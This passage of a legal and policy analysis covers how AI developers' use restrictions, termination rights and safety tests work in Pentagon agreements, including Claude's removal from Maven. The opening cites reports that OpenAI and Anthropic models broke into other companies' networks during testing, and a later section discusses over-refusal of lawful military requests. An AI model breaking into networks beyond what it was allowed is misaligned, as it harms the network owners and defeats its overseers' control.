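The contracts describe the companies' risk forecasts as a way for DOD "to avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objects that a company reporting on its own products has a conflict of interest, and she would rather rely on independent assessments. She told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and emphasized risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether the labs are fit to help build guardrails, citing recent cases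 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during testing.

Khlaaf is right that DOD should not depend on these forecasts alone. A company that wants a larger contract has an incentive to play down faults that might delay it. But the forecasts are still useful to DOD, because developers see their new models before anyone else does. The public learned of the break-ins from the companies' own disclosures. DOD could use the forecasts to decide what to test and then have someone other than the developer do the testing.

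Independent testers would need their own rights under the agreement, including at least access to the model version the military uses, permission to report their results to DOD, and protection from a license term that forbids probing the model for weaknesses. The developer could grant all of this through a hosted account, without handing over the weights.

DOD also plans to convene an AI working group, which OpenAI expects to be an important forum for discussing new capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI lists leaders from the AI labs, cloud providers and DOD's policy and operational staff as members, but no independent evaluators. Outsiders cannot check whether any of the companies has negotiated access to usage records. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) announced that she had urged seven of the eight companies on the classified networks to publish their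 contracts in full. The eighth, OpenAI, had already published excerpts, but none deals with rights in adapted models.

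## Ending the agreement and settling disputes

A developer that finds evidence of a forbidden use needs a way to act on it. In a standard contract, a statute and standard clauses determine what happens next, and they mostly favor continuing the work. In an OT, the developer has only the process it negotiated.

### Disputes under a standard contract

Congress passed the Contract Disputes Act in 1978 to make settling disputes with federal agencies more consistent. Until then, the process depended on the agency and the type of dispute, according to the reference chapter *Contract Disputes Act*. The Act covers executive agencies' contracts to buy goods, services or construction. A company first submits its claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. If the officer rejects the claim, the company can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the US Court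 of Federal Claims.

Meanwhile, the company usually has to keep working. The Act lets the government require a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" and to follow the contracting officer's decision until the dispute is over. An article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains that the military still needs the contractor's support while the two sides resolve the dispute.

The basic disputes clause imposes this duty only for claims "arising under" the contract, meaning claims that another clause, such as the changes clause, can resolve. A complaint that DOD had used a model in a forbidden way might not qualify, because no standard clause provides a remedy for it. The developer could then argue that it was free to stop work, but DOD could treat the stoppage as a default. DOD also has a stricter version of the clause, which extends the duty to claims "relating to" the contract.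 Under Subpart 233.2 of the DFARS, officials must use the stricter version when they buy aircraft, naval vessels, missile systems, tracked combat vehicles and related electronic systems. A contract for a combat vehicle's targeting model would therefore probably include it.

Tillipman points out that the company's eventual remedy is usually money. This works well enough for a contractor that wants payment for extra work, but does much less for a developer with a safety complaint. If DOD pays its bills but uses a model for forbidden surveillance, most of the harm falls on the people under surveillance, and the developer may struggle to show any financial loss.

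A use restriction still gives the developer a legal claim it would otherwise lack. Tillipman observed in Washington Technology that OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if its contract repeats the constitutional limit, it can treat a violation as a breach of contract.

The government can leave a contract much more easily than a contractor can. It may terminate any FAR contract for convenience, meaning at any time and without any fault by the contractor, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Tools of the Trade*. Contractors have no matching general right. After terminating, the government owes a settlement that generally covers work done and the costs of stopping, but not the profit the company expected from the rest of the contract.

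### What the parties to an OT have to write down

The Contract Disputes Act does not cover OTs. The Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2023) acknowledges this and advises DOD officials to consider writing their own dispute process. With a lawyer's help, they can set up escalation steps that settle disagreements at the lowest possible level before anyone sues. They can also set deadlines for raising and responding to a dispute, and specify which defenses a company loses if it delays.

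DOD advises that the agreement state when each side may terminate it, in whole or in part, how much notice each must give, and how to calculate any final payment. DOD also recommends that the government keep a right to terminate if funding runs short.

This advice does not mention cure periods, which give a party in breach time to fix the breach, or a company's right to suspend service during a dispute. A developer that wants either has to ask for it. The developer can cite the phrase "in part" to support its request, because an agreement that allows partial termination could also allow the developer to withdraw a single function.

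DOD also advises officials that they may want a right to change the agreement without the company's consent, for example to make sure that it meets critical requirements. It suggests deciding in advance whether the company would receive compensation. If a developer accepted a broad version of this right, DOD could delete a use restriction after signing and offer only money in return, so the developer should exempt the safety terms.

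It is less clear which court would hear a claim for breach of an OT. The most likely is the Court of Federal Claims, because the Tucker Act gives it jurisdiction over claims "founded on express or implied contracts with the United States", as American Inns of Court (2016) summarized it. An OT contains binding promises on both sides, but section 4021 describes OTs as transactions "other than contracts". A developer could answer that Congress meant to distinguish OTs from procurement contracts, not to make them unenforceable.

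The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for DOD, appears to take the developer's side on this point. Its template for new agreements, *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025), allows either party to go to the Court of Federal Claims after completing the internal dispute process. However, the parties cannot give a court jurisdiction by naming it in their agreement. Even if the court accepted the case, it would normally award money and generally could not order DOD to stop using a model in a particular way.

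### Whether a developer has a right to leave

Under DARPA's 2025 template, either party may terminate after consulting the other and giving written notice, but only on a reasonable determination that the program "will not produce beneficial results". A breached use restriction doesn't fit this test well, because a forbidden surveillance program might produce the results DOD wanted.

An undated template, DARPA's *Other Transaction for Prototypes*, gives the company less power to end the agreement. The government may terminate by written notice after consultation, but the company may only request termination, 60 days in advance, and the government may refuse. Companies can propose changes to the template if they give reasons, but DARPA may reject the changes.

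CDAO, not DARPA, signed the 2025 frontier AI agreements, so their terms may differ. Still, the templates suggest that a developer is unlikely to get a right to exit over misuse unless it asks for one. DOD's examples of when a company might seek to terminate are also commercial: the technology is worth less than expected, or the government acts too slowly.

Leaving the agreement may also cost the developer money. A company that terminates under the 2025 template cannot claim payment beyond the last milestone it completed and was paid for. The Department of Defense guide also suggests that the government might recover its investment.

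The public record of the 2025 agreements does not show whether the four companies got better terms. The Intercept's account of the released documents describes no termination or dispute provisions, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because the documents were redacted and some agreements had not yet been released. The government also promised The Intercept a corrected modification P00003, which could matter because an amendment can change exit rights as well as deliverables.

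OpenAI wrote of its contract in February 2026, "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms," and added that it did not expect this to happen. The contract language it published does not include a termination clause. The phrase "as with any contract" suggests that OpenAI may be relying on the general rule that a serious breach by one side frees the other from its obligations. A minor breach would not be enough, and a company that ended the agreement after mistaking a minor breach for a serious one would itself be in breach.

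According to Tillipman's article in Washington Technology, the scope of OpenAI's right to end the agreement depends on notice, cure and dispute provisions that nobody has disclosed. OpenAI would also have to prove that a violation occurred. Since most of its published limits refer to existing law, that could mean showing that DOD's lawyers were wrong about what the law allows.

### A forbidden use from day 0 to exit

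Suppose an OT forbids searching purchased location data on Americans, and a military command begins running 200 such searches a day. The developer learns of the searches from one of its cleared engineers on day 40. The agreement gives DOD 30 days to cure a breach. If DOD doesn't, the dispute goes to a board of two senior executives, one from each side, and then to a senior DOD official. After the official rules, the developer may leave the agreement on 30 days' notice, whatever the ruling.

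The board and its two 30-day stages follow DARPA's templates. The other numbers are illustrative, including the 60 days for the official's review. The templates set no deadline for that review.

| Day | What happens | Forbidden searches so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The command starts the searches | 0 |
| 40 | The developer learns of them | 8,000 |
| 45 | The developer sends notice and the cure period begins | 9,000 |
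| 75 | DOD maintains that the searches are allowed; the developer formally asks the board for a decision | 15,000 |
| 105 | DOD submits its written position | 21,000 |
| 135 | The two executives fail to agree; the developer asks for the official's review | 27,000 |
| 195 | The official rules for DOD and the developer gives notice that it is leaving | 39,000 |
| 225 | Service ends | 45,000 |

About 82 percent of the searches take place after the developer has found out about them, so finding out sooner would help little. If the developer learned of the searches on day 5 instead of day 40, every later step would also come 35 days earlier, but DOD would still run 38,000 searches before the service ended.

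Late discovery can do more damage to the legal claim. Under both templates, a party cannot get relief for a dispute that arose more than three months before its formal notice, unless DARPA's director waives the limit. If the three months start with the first search, the developer in this example makes its formal request with about two weeks to spare. If it had learned of the searches on day 60, the cure period would have ended after the limit. It could argue that each new search began a new dispute, but it might still lose its claim over the earliest searches. To avoid this, a developer can ask for the three months to start at discovery and pause during the cure period.

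The developer might recover very little even if it won. Both templates limit damages to direct losses and cap them at the funding DARPA has paid out by the time the dispute arises. If OpenAI's agreement has a similar cap, the company could recover no more than the roughly $2 million that HigherGov shows for it, leaving aside any classified funding. The cap also helps developers by limiting what the government could claim from a company that left without good grounds.

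A right to suspend one function would change the timeline much more than faster discovery alone. If the developer could block location searches two days after giving notice, the searches would stop on day 47, after 9,400 had been run. That is 79 percent fewer than in the table, and the command could keep using the model for everything else during the dispute. Early discovery would then make a large difference, because a developer that learned of the searches on day 5 and gave notice on day 10 could stop them on day 12, after 2,400.

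The developer needs the technical means to use such a right. OpenAI could perhaps use its classifiers to block one category of request. Anthropic had no access to its deployed models, and a developer in that position would need DOD or the cloud operator to promise to turn the function off.

Suspension is no help against a single forbidden airstrike, which is over before anyone can give notice.

### How well termination works as a safeguard

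A developer that terminated its agreement over a breach in one part of the military, such as a surveillance program, would also withdraw the model from people who use it for logistics or to defend networks. It might tolerate a fairly serious violation to avoid doing that, and DOD might expect it to.

A developer may not be able to withdraw its model at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. She concludes that in national security "termination may not be available". Even without such powers, a copy that runs on DOD's systems does not stop working when its license ends. The developer would have a claim for unauthorized use, which is another dispute about money. A developer that hosts its own model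 can switch it off, though the government could still try to compel the developer to continue providing it.

A defender of termination rights could reply that they have most of their effect before anyone uses them. An officer who knows that the whole command could lose its best model over a forbidden search has a reason not to run one. DOD's lawyers have a similar reason to settle a doubtful case early. If the threat of termination works, outsiders will see no terminations, so their absence is not evidence that the right is useless.

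But deterrence requires DOD to believe that the developer would really leave and that losing it would hurt. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he hoped having the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Tillipman. On that view, OpenAI's leverage comes from the quality of its models and would shrink if a competitor caught up. DOD also has agreements with several other suppliers, so losing any one of them would hurt it less. That weakens a threat to leave, though it also gives DOD less reason to hold on to an unwilling developer. Any company considering such a threat must now also consider that DOD went on to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

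The government has a strong case for continuity because withdrawing a tool mid-operation may endanger soldiers and civilians who had nothing to do with the breach. The developer may also be wrong about what happened, especially if it has seen only a few of the prompts. Under the Contract Disputes Act, the contractor has to wait and is compensated later. That is fair when the contractor has lost money, but it works poorly when the complaint is about surveillance or the use of force, because paying the developer later does nothing for the people affected.

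An OT could divide the risk differently. It could let the developer suspend the disputed function at short notice but require it to keep the rest of the service running, even after it decided to leave, until DOD had time to switch suppliers. Amodei offered a transition of this kind in February 2026. The developer would have no veto if DOD kept the power to restore the function for an urgent operation, but a named senior official would have to take responsibility by signing a written order, which would also preserve evidence for a later claim. DOD might still refuse these terms, because an operation could depend on the disputed function, and even a short interruption while an official signs the order could be dangerous.

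## When the model reaches the military through another contractor

The military often gets a model from a company that did not train it. An integrator may build the model into a larger system, or a cloud company may resell access to it. The developer's restrictions are then part of its license with that company, and DOD may never have agreed to them. Tillipman points out that rights and restrictions can be spread across several layers of contracts, so a developer's own agreement with DOD may not fully determine how the military uses its model.

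### How a restriction gets lost between contracts

Flow-down means passing a term from one contract to the contracts beneath it. In defense contracting, it mostly serves the government. DOD puts a clause in its agreement with the main supplier, called the prime contractor, and requires the prime to repeat the clause in its subcontracts. A use restriction has to go the other way, because it starts in the developer's license to the integrator and limits DOD only if the integrator persuades DOD to accept it too.

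Suppose again that a military command searches purchased location data on Americans, this time through an integrator's platform, and that the developer's license forbids such searches. The result depends on which contracts between the developer and the command include that restriction.

| Where the restriction appears | Has DOD broken a promise? | Who can complain to DOD |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the developer's license to the integrator | No | Nobody |
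| Also in the integrator's agreement with DOD | Yes | The integrator |
| In both, with a term that lets the developer enforce it | Yes | The integrator and probably the developer |
| In the developer's own DOD agreement, covering its models however DOD obtains them | Yes | The developer |

In the first row, the integrator may not have broken its promise. If it promised only that it would not use the model for surveillance, it can answer that the command ran the searches. The developer needs a promise that also covers the integrator's customers. Each contract in the chain also has to keep the restriction's meaning. If an integrator changes a ban on "mass surveillance" to a ban on "unlawful surveillance", the developer loses the protection it wanted, because DOD considers these searches lawful.

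In the second row, the developer depends on the integrator to act. A subcontractor has no contract with the government, so it generally cannot sue the government for breach. The prime contractor can bring a claim on the subcontractor's behalf, but usually only if the prime would itself owe the subcontractor money. The prime would also have to challenge what may be its largest customer over a search that cost the prime nothing.

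Software companies have tried to get around this by arguing that the license makes them a party to a contract with the government. In *Avue Technologies v. HHS* (2024), a developer sold its software to a federal agency through a reseller, and the reseller's government contract included the developer's license terms. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that a contract appeals board could hear the developer's claim, but did not decide whether those terms gave the developer a contract with the government.

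Even without a DOD contract, a developer may also have a copyright claim if the restriction defines the scope of the license and the military exceeds that scope. However, under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner can recover only money when the government, or a contractor acting with its authorization, infringes a copyright. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

### How Claude reached classified networks

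Anthropic's models reached the military through partners before the company had its own DOD agreement. In November 2024, Anthropic announced an alliance with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense contracts. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the alliance brought Claude to defense and intelligence agencies in an environment certified at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret. Palantir boasted that it was the first partner to bring Claude into classified settings. Claude later became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines classified data to help commanders find and rank targets.

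DOD began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic signed its own prototype OT four months later. That agreement was separate from the arrangement that put Claude into Maven, so two sets of terms covered the same family of models.

The partners had agreed to a special version of Anthropic's usage policy for DOD work. As of January 2026, it was looser than the commercial version, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The partners' own agreements with DOD are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether those prohibitions also bound the department.

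The March 2026 memo that justified excluding Anthropic suggests that DOD paid attention to the terms. In it, Emil Michael complained that the company had questioned a use "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service of their existing contract" with DOD's prime contractor. Because DOD relied on what those terms allowed, it would look inconsistent if it later called their prohibitions a private matter between two companies. However, DOD does not become a party to the contract by citing it.

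Hegseth's "any lawful use" order made the integrator's position harder because it would apply to an integrator's contract too. An integrator that accepted the language while its license still banned two uses would owe DOD permissions it had no right to give. In the fall of 2025, when DOD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, DOD asked for a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Changing the license this way would have removed the conflict, because the permission would have covered every layer of contractors.

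Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later told the newsletter Stratechery, "Yes, we were stuck in the middle" (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). He added that many of those involved had probably not handled the dispute well.

### Venezuela, Iran and what Anthropic knew

Press reports in February 2026 said that the military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On February 27, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave DOD six months to phase them out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) recounts a CBS News report that the military used Claude in the war. This use did not break the order because DOD was still within the phase-out period.

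According to Capital Brief, the Washington Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets. Tillipman, citing the same newspaper, wrote that Claude was generating proposed targets. Sankar rejects the idea that AI picks targets and describes targeting as a process. According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

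These accounts can all be true, because software can propose a target that a person then approves. In that case the military would not have violated Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. But if Sankar's figures are right (his company sells the system), one person now does work that once took about 4,000 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. That leaves about 14 seconds per strike. A ban on weapons with no human in the loop does not set how much attention the human must give. The integrator designs the screens and the steps of the process, so it has more influence over that than the developer.

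Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it had no direct way to learn any of this, but it could ask the companies in between. An Anthropic executive once commented on a military operation to a vendor of operational support software. Michael later cited the comment as evidence that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. The court record identifies neither the vendor nor the operation, though Palantir and Venezuela would fit.

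The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record did not explain what the executive had asked. The concern could have been whether Claude could do the task, or whether the operation was legal or moral. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told DOD that the company had no objection to it. DOD nonetheless counted the question against Anthropic when it excluded the company. A developer without access to records can hardly check compliance except by asking, though a commander may reasonably dislike a supplier asking about a live operation. The next developer may decide it is safer not to ask.

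### How long removal took

The government's decision to exclude Anthropic passed down through the layers of contracts much faster than Anthropic's restrictions could have. On February 27, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 5, DOD's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and told officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defense suppliers. By the next day, some contractors were already cutting ties, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

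Government lawyers then described a narrower exclusion in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor to a DOD prime contractor for a specific project. Under their reading, a contractor could still use Claude under a general license to write software for a national-security system, unless DOD separately told it not to. The same distinction affects safety terms, because a company that uses a model under a general license has no subcontract that could carry a project-specific restriction. The developer has only its ordinary usage policy.

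DOD missed the six-month deadline for replacing the model, which fell in late August. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that DOD would finish by the end of the month. He also said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, 220 days after the order and more than a month past the deadline, a Pentagon official said that DOD had stopped using Anthropic's products. Nobody has explained the delay.

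The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former defense officials and contractors who worked on the Pentagon's AI projects, disagree with Michael about Maven. According to Genbeta's summary of their account, Claude was still part of Maven after the August deadline, and the military used it until late September for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. By Michael's own figure, about a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude in September, so they disagree mainly about where that tenth was. Both accounts could be partly right if Maven's main functions had switched while some units kept older applications running. Michael had a reason to present the change as smooth, and the BBC's sources may have known only their own part of the system.

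Later statements indicate that the change is complete. Sankar said on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, and that DOD was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. In an interview published on October 29, he said that Palantir still worked with Anthropic, but he did not suggest that Claude had returned to the Pentagon's systems. The legal dispute continues. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) appeared in September, and Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since requested a rehearing by the full court.

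The seven-month removal shows that an integrator can make a model hard to withdraw, which gives the developer some leverage during the removal. But it also taught DOD and Palantir to avoid that dependence. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, whoever made it. Users who build applications on Palantir's platform choose which model to use, and Palantir has since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely, so the next developer to insist on a restriction will be easier to replace.

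### Google and Project Maven

Google, the best-known AI supplier to the original Project Maven, also worked through an intermediary, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. DOD started the project in 2017 to analyze drone footage. Many Google employees learned of the work only in early 2018, and about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. Google said that its software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". That described Google's task, but Google could not control what analysts did with a flagged image.

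In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025. Letting the contract lapse was simple because Google did not have to prove that DOD had broken a term or persuade ECS Federal to bring a claim. But Google had to accept that the project would use its work until the contract ran out.

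The lapse stopped Google's engineers from improving the system, but other contractors continued Maven, and Palantir eventually supplied the platform that included Claude. Google had ended its custom work, but its standard cloud computing service was still available to the company that replaced it. The Intercept reported in 2019 that this company would run some of the Maven work on that service.

Letting an agreement lapse is most effective when the customer needs the developer's continuing labor. It is less effective once the model is finished, because the integrator's copy keeps working. Anthropic also had less choice about timing than Google did, because Hegseth ordered it in February to keep supplying DOD for up to six months.

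### OpenAI's models in other companies' systems

The same question now applies to OpenAI's models. Microsoft and Amazon both sell access to them through their clouds, and both have agreements for DOD's classified networks. OpenAI's models are also in Maven. Michael said Maven's users had liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic".

The published limits in OpenAI's DOD agreement may not cover these routes. The main sentence on surveillance restricts the use of "the AI system". If the unpublished definition of that phrase covers only what OpenAI supplies under the agreement, the limit does not apply to a military command that uses the same model through Microsoft. Microsoft's terms with DOD would apply instead, along with any terms OpenAI required Microsoft to pass on. If the definition covers OpenAI's models wherever DOD uses them, the limit still applies when the model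 comes through Microsoft, because DOD itself agreed to it.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies has the same gap, because an agency that buys a model from a cloud company could argue that it is using the cloud company's service.

Control over safeguards is even less likely to follow the model. OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety stack applies to a deployment that OpenAI runs. A cloud company that hosts a model may run its own classifiers and decide which requests to block. Cloud companies have reasons to screen for misuse and may do it well, but OpenAI could not promise DOD or the public that a classifier it doesn't operate will enforce its red lines. None of the published material identifies who runs the safeguards for ChatGPT inside Maven.

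OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the definition. A developer still negotiating could copy the form of the clause DOD proposed to Anthropic and write that its restrictions apply to all use of its models by DOD and DOD's contractors and subcontractors. DOD might object that its purchasing offices would then have to check every cloud order against an agreement that few of them have seen.

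### What a developer can ask for

A developer can require flow-down by conditioning its license on the integrator copying the restriction word for word into its agreement with DOD. The developer should also ask for a term that lets it enforce the restriction directly. This approach closes the gap with the least burden on the developer, but the integrator has to persuade DOD to accept the restriction. An integrator that can switch models in its platform may prefer to drop the developer. The requirement is most realistic when customers ask for the model by name, or in a commercial purchase, where the integrator can attach the developer's license and rely on DOD's rule of buying under customary terms.

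Naming the permitted end uses avoids arguments about what "surveillance" means. A license limited to logistics and translation, for example, does not cover targeting, so the developer does not need to define an autonomous weapon. But such a license is less flexible, because military users constantly find new purposes for a general-purpose model and each one would need an amendment. DOD may be unable to describe a classified purpose to the developer, and it may feel that having to ask gives the developer the kind of approval role that Michael accused Anthropic of wanting.

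A right to audit the integrator would help the developer detect breaches of its terms. The integrator may hold the logs of a system it runs, so the developer could send cleared staff to inspect a sample, or accept a yearly certificate from an outside reviewer. This works only if DOD lets the integrator share the records. Audits also cost money and strain goodwill, and DOD's reaction to one executive's question suggests how it might respond to a formal inspection. An agreed schedule would help, because DOD would be less likely to mistake a routine audit for an objection to a particular operation.

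The developer can also refuse to sell through intermediaries and contract only with DOD. It then has a direct claim and negotiates its own wording. This route is slower, since Anthropic had to go through 18 months of vetting to be cleared to support classified work, and the developer has to build or rent a classified system to run the model. It also loses customers who want a complete platform. A command that plans its operations in Maven would have to leave Maven to use the developer's model, while several competitors' models are already available there.

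## How a prototype becomes a production contract

The four 2025 awards pay for prototypes. If DOD wants to use a prototype widely, it will usually make a further agreement with the developer. The safety terms in the prototype OT do not carry over automatically, so the two sides have to negotiate them again after both have spent money on the model.

### The steps in the statute

The U.S. Code defines follow-on production as an award "to produce, sustain, or otherwise implement the results" of a successful prototype project. Congress added this definition in December 2024. It fits AI models well because it covers "continued or expanded use", which includes giving a chatbot to more users even though nobody manufactures anything.

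Under 10 U.S.C. 4022(f), DOD can give follow-on production work to a prototype's developer without a new competition if it used competitive procedures to choose the participants in the prototype project and they successfully completed it. The award may be a production OT or a standard contract, but DOD does not have to make one, so a developer that meets every goal still has no right to production work.

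If the production work will cost more than $100 million, including all options, a senior official must find in writing that using the authority is "essential to meet critical national security objectives". The official must also notify the congressional defense committees, but only when making the award, so the committees have no time to object beforehand.

The Department of Defense's August 2025 memo, *Authority for Use of Other Transactions for Prototype Projects*, names the approving officials. The service's acquisition executive approves for the Army, Navy and Air Force, and the under secretary for acquisition or the under secretary for research and engineering approves for combatant commands and most defense agencies. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering. DOD counts each transaction separately, so two awards of $90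 million each would both stay below the threshold. It also requires separate approval for each phase, so approving a prototype does not approve production.

According to the Department of Defense guide, one prototype can lead to production awards from several organizations, including ones that did not award the prototype. For example, an Army contracting office awarded a prototype OT on behalf of the Air Force's air operations center program, and the Air Force then awarded the production OT itself. Each organization can negotiate different terms, so a developer that persuaded CDAO to accept a ban on surveillance might have to persuade a military command too.

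### Who decides that a prototype succeeded

DOD decides. Its guide treats a prototype project as complete once the appropriate approving official finds in writing that the work did at least one of the following:

- met the project's key technical goals;
- satisfied the success metrics in the agreement;
- achieved a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies production.

The Department of Defense (2022) clarified in a rule that if production will use a standard contract, the contracting officer who signs it should ask the agreements officer for the OT whether the prototype succeeded, and does not judge this independently. The judgment therefore stays close to the people who ran the prototype, who may want to call it a success. An outside tester has no part in the decision unless the agreement provides for one.

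The success metrics are a good place for safety tests because DOD has to document success before it can use this route to production. A developer and DOD might agree on two tests of 500 prompts each. In the first, the model must refuse at least 98 percent of the requests the agreement forbids. In the second, it may refuse no more than 2 percent of legitimate military requests. They need both tests because a model that refused everything would pass the first, and a model with no safeguards would pass the second. Other metrics could cover whether the system keeps complete logs and whether operators can restore an earlier version.

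These tests would also help DOD find out before wide deployment whether a model fails under pressure. The second test addresses commanders' complaint about tools that refuse lawful work.

But a failed safety test would not necessarily stop production. DOD needs only one of the three grounds, and it could decide that a model that failed the test had still met the key technical goals. The guide also lets officials update the goals and metrics during the project, and only recommends that they share the changes with the company. DOD may also move one useful part of a project into production while other parts, possibly including a safety evaluation, are unfinished.

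A developer can ask for a term under which both sides must sign any change to the safety tests, and no part of the project is complete until the model passes them. DOD might reasonably worry that a badly designed test would then hold back a useful tool. The tests also cover only the version tested. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so the production agreement would have to require the same tests for each new version.

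### The REAN Cloud award

In 2018 a production award of nearly $1 billion fell through because the Army had not met the statute's conditions. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc.* (2018) describes the case in detail.

In January 2017, an accident damaged servers used by US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The command wanted to move its old applications to the cloud quickly. It turned to DIUx, a DOD office that buys commercial technology, which published a call for ideas that March. Twenty-one companies responded, and two, including REAN Cloud, received requests for full proposals. In May the Army signed a prototype other transaction (OT) agreement with REAN for about $2.4 million, to move up to six applications to Amazon's cloud. A modification in August added work on moving whole "enclaves" instead of single applications, and raised the value to about $9.0 million.

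On February 1, 2018, the Army gave REAN a production OT worth up to $950 million, without a new competition. That ceiling was more than 100 times the value of the enlarged prototype and about eight times the command's cost estimate of $117 million. Other parts of DOD could place orders under the agreement.

Oracle, a rival cloud company, protested on February 20. Nine days later, senior DOD officials ordered the ceiling cut by 93 percent, to $65 million, and limited the work to Transportation Command. GAO, which audits agencies and also decides contract protests, still ruled for Oracle on May 31, on two grounds.

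The first was that the prototype OT did not mention production. Under the statute at the time, DOD could make a follow-on award without competition only if the prototype agreement itself provided for one. The Army pointed to a general DIUx announcement that mentioned "possible follow-on production", but GAO rejected that argument because the announcement was not an agreement.

GAO also found that REAN had not completed the prototype. The Army argued that REAN had finished the parts the Army was buying. GAO replied that the August modification had added the enclave work to the project, and that this work was still under way. It recommended that the Army terminate the production OT. FedScoop's *From $1B to nothing* reported that REAN would likely get nothing.

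One of Oracle's arguments was that moving applications to a commercial cloud was too ordinary to count as a prototype. GAO disagreed because the project tested whether the method would work for DOD. That reasoning matters for trials of existing AI models.

The ruling on completion could help protect a safety evaluation. If the parties modify the project to include one, it becomes part of the work the developer must complete, and a competitor could challenge a production award that DOD made before the evaluation was finished. The developer that won the award would have little reason to challenge it.

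### What has changed since 2018

DOD first responded by defining "successful completion" in a November 2018 memo, and a new OT guide followed in December, according to Inside Defense.

Congress then removed most of the first ground for the Oracle decision. Since December 2022, DOD has been able to award production work even if the request for proposals did not mention it, and DOD changed its rules to match. In December 2024, Congress also allowed DOD to make separate production awards in addition to any that the prototype agreement provides for. If a prototype agreement did not mention production, as REAN's did not, that omission would probably no longer prevent a production award.

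DOD no longer has to state in a prototype agreement that production might follow, which puts developers at a disadvantage. The requirement gave them a natural opportunity to ask which terms would apply to production. DOD's guide still recommends giving notice, but the parties can now put off discussing production until the prototype is finished.

The rule on completion has changed less. Participants must still have "successfully completed the prototype project provided for in the transaction", the wording GAO applied in 2018. Congress has since added that DOD may make an award when "an individual prototype or prototype subproject as part of a consortium" is complete. A consortium is a group of companies and universities that DOD funds through one agreement. If "as part of a consortium" applies to both individual prototypes and subprojects, the addition does not help DOD with a single-company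 agreement like OpenAI's, and an unfinished safety evaluation could still block production. Under the broader reading in DOD's guide, any useful part can move to production before the whole project is complete.

It is also unsettled who can hear a protest about an OT, and when. GAO reviews only whether an agency was entitled to use its OT authority. According to PubKGroup, the Court of Federal Claims goes further and treats a follow-on production OT as a procurement it can review, because DOD is acquiring products or services. In *Raytheon v. United States* (February 2025), the court called itself "the de facto forum" for protests about OTs.

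Another judge of the same court was more cautious a few months later. The Army was running a staged competition to replace five of its business systems with one, and had kept only Accenture for the final prototype stage. Telesto, a competitor, protested before the Army had awarded a production contract. Law360's *Measuring The Scope Of COFC's Telesto Bid Protest Ruling* (2025) describes the decision as more restrictive than other recent rulings. The decision does not bind other judges, and the judge asked Congress and the appeals court for guidance, according to Centre Law Group's *The Telesto Decision*. *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (McCarty, May 2026) still described the area as a legal gray zone.

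A developer that lost production work because it insisted on a use restriction would probably gain little from a protest. Under the statute, DOD "may" make the follow-on award, so the developer would have to show that DOD broke a rule in choosing someone else. DOD can also buy under a different statute instead of making a follow-on award. The Air Force once tested light attack aircraft under its prototype authority, then bought some from one manufacturer under a statute for experimental purchases. A competitor protested, and GAO found nothing in either statute to prevent the switch, according to PubKGroup's *Agency's Prior Use of Prototype Other Transactions Authority*.

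### How often prototypes reach production

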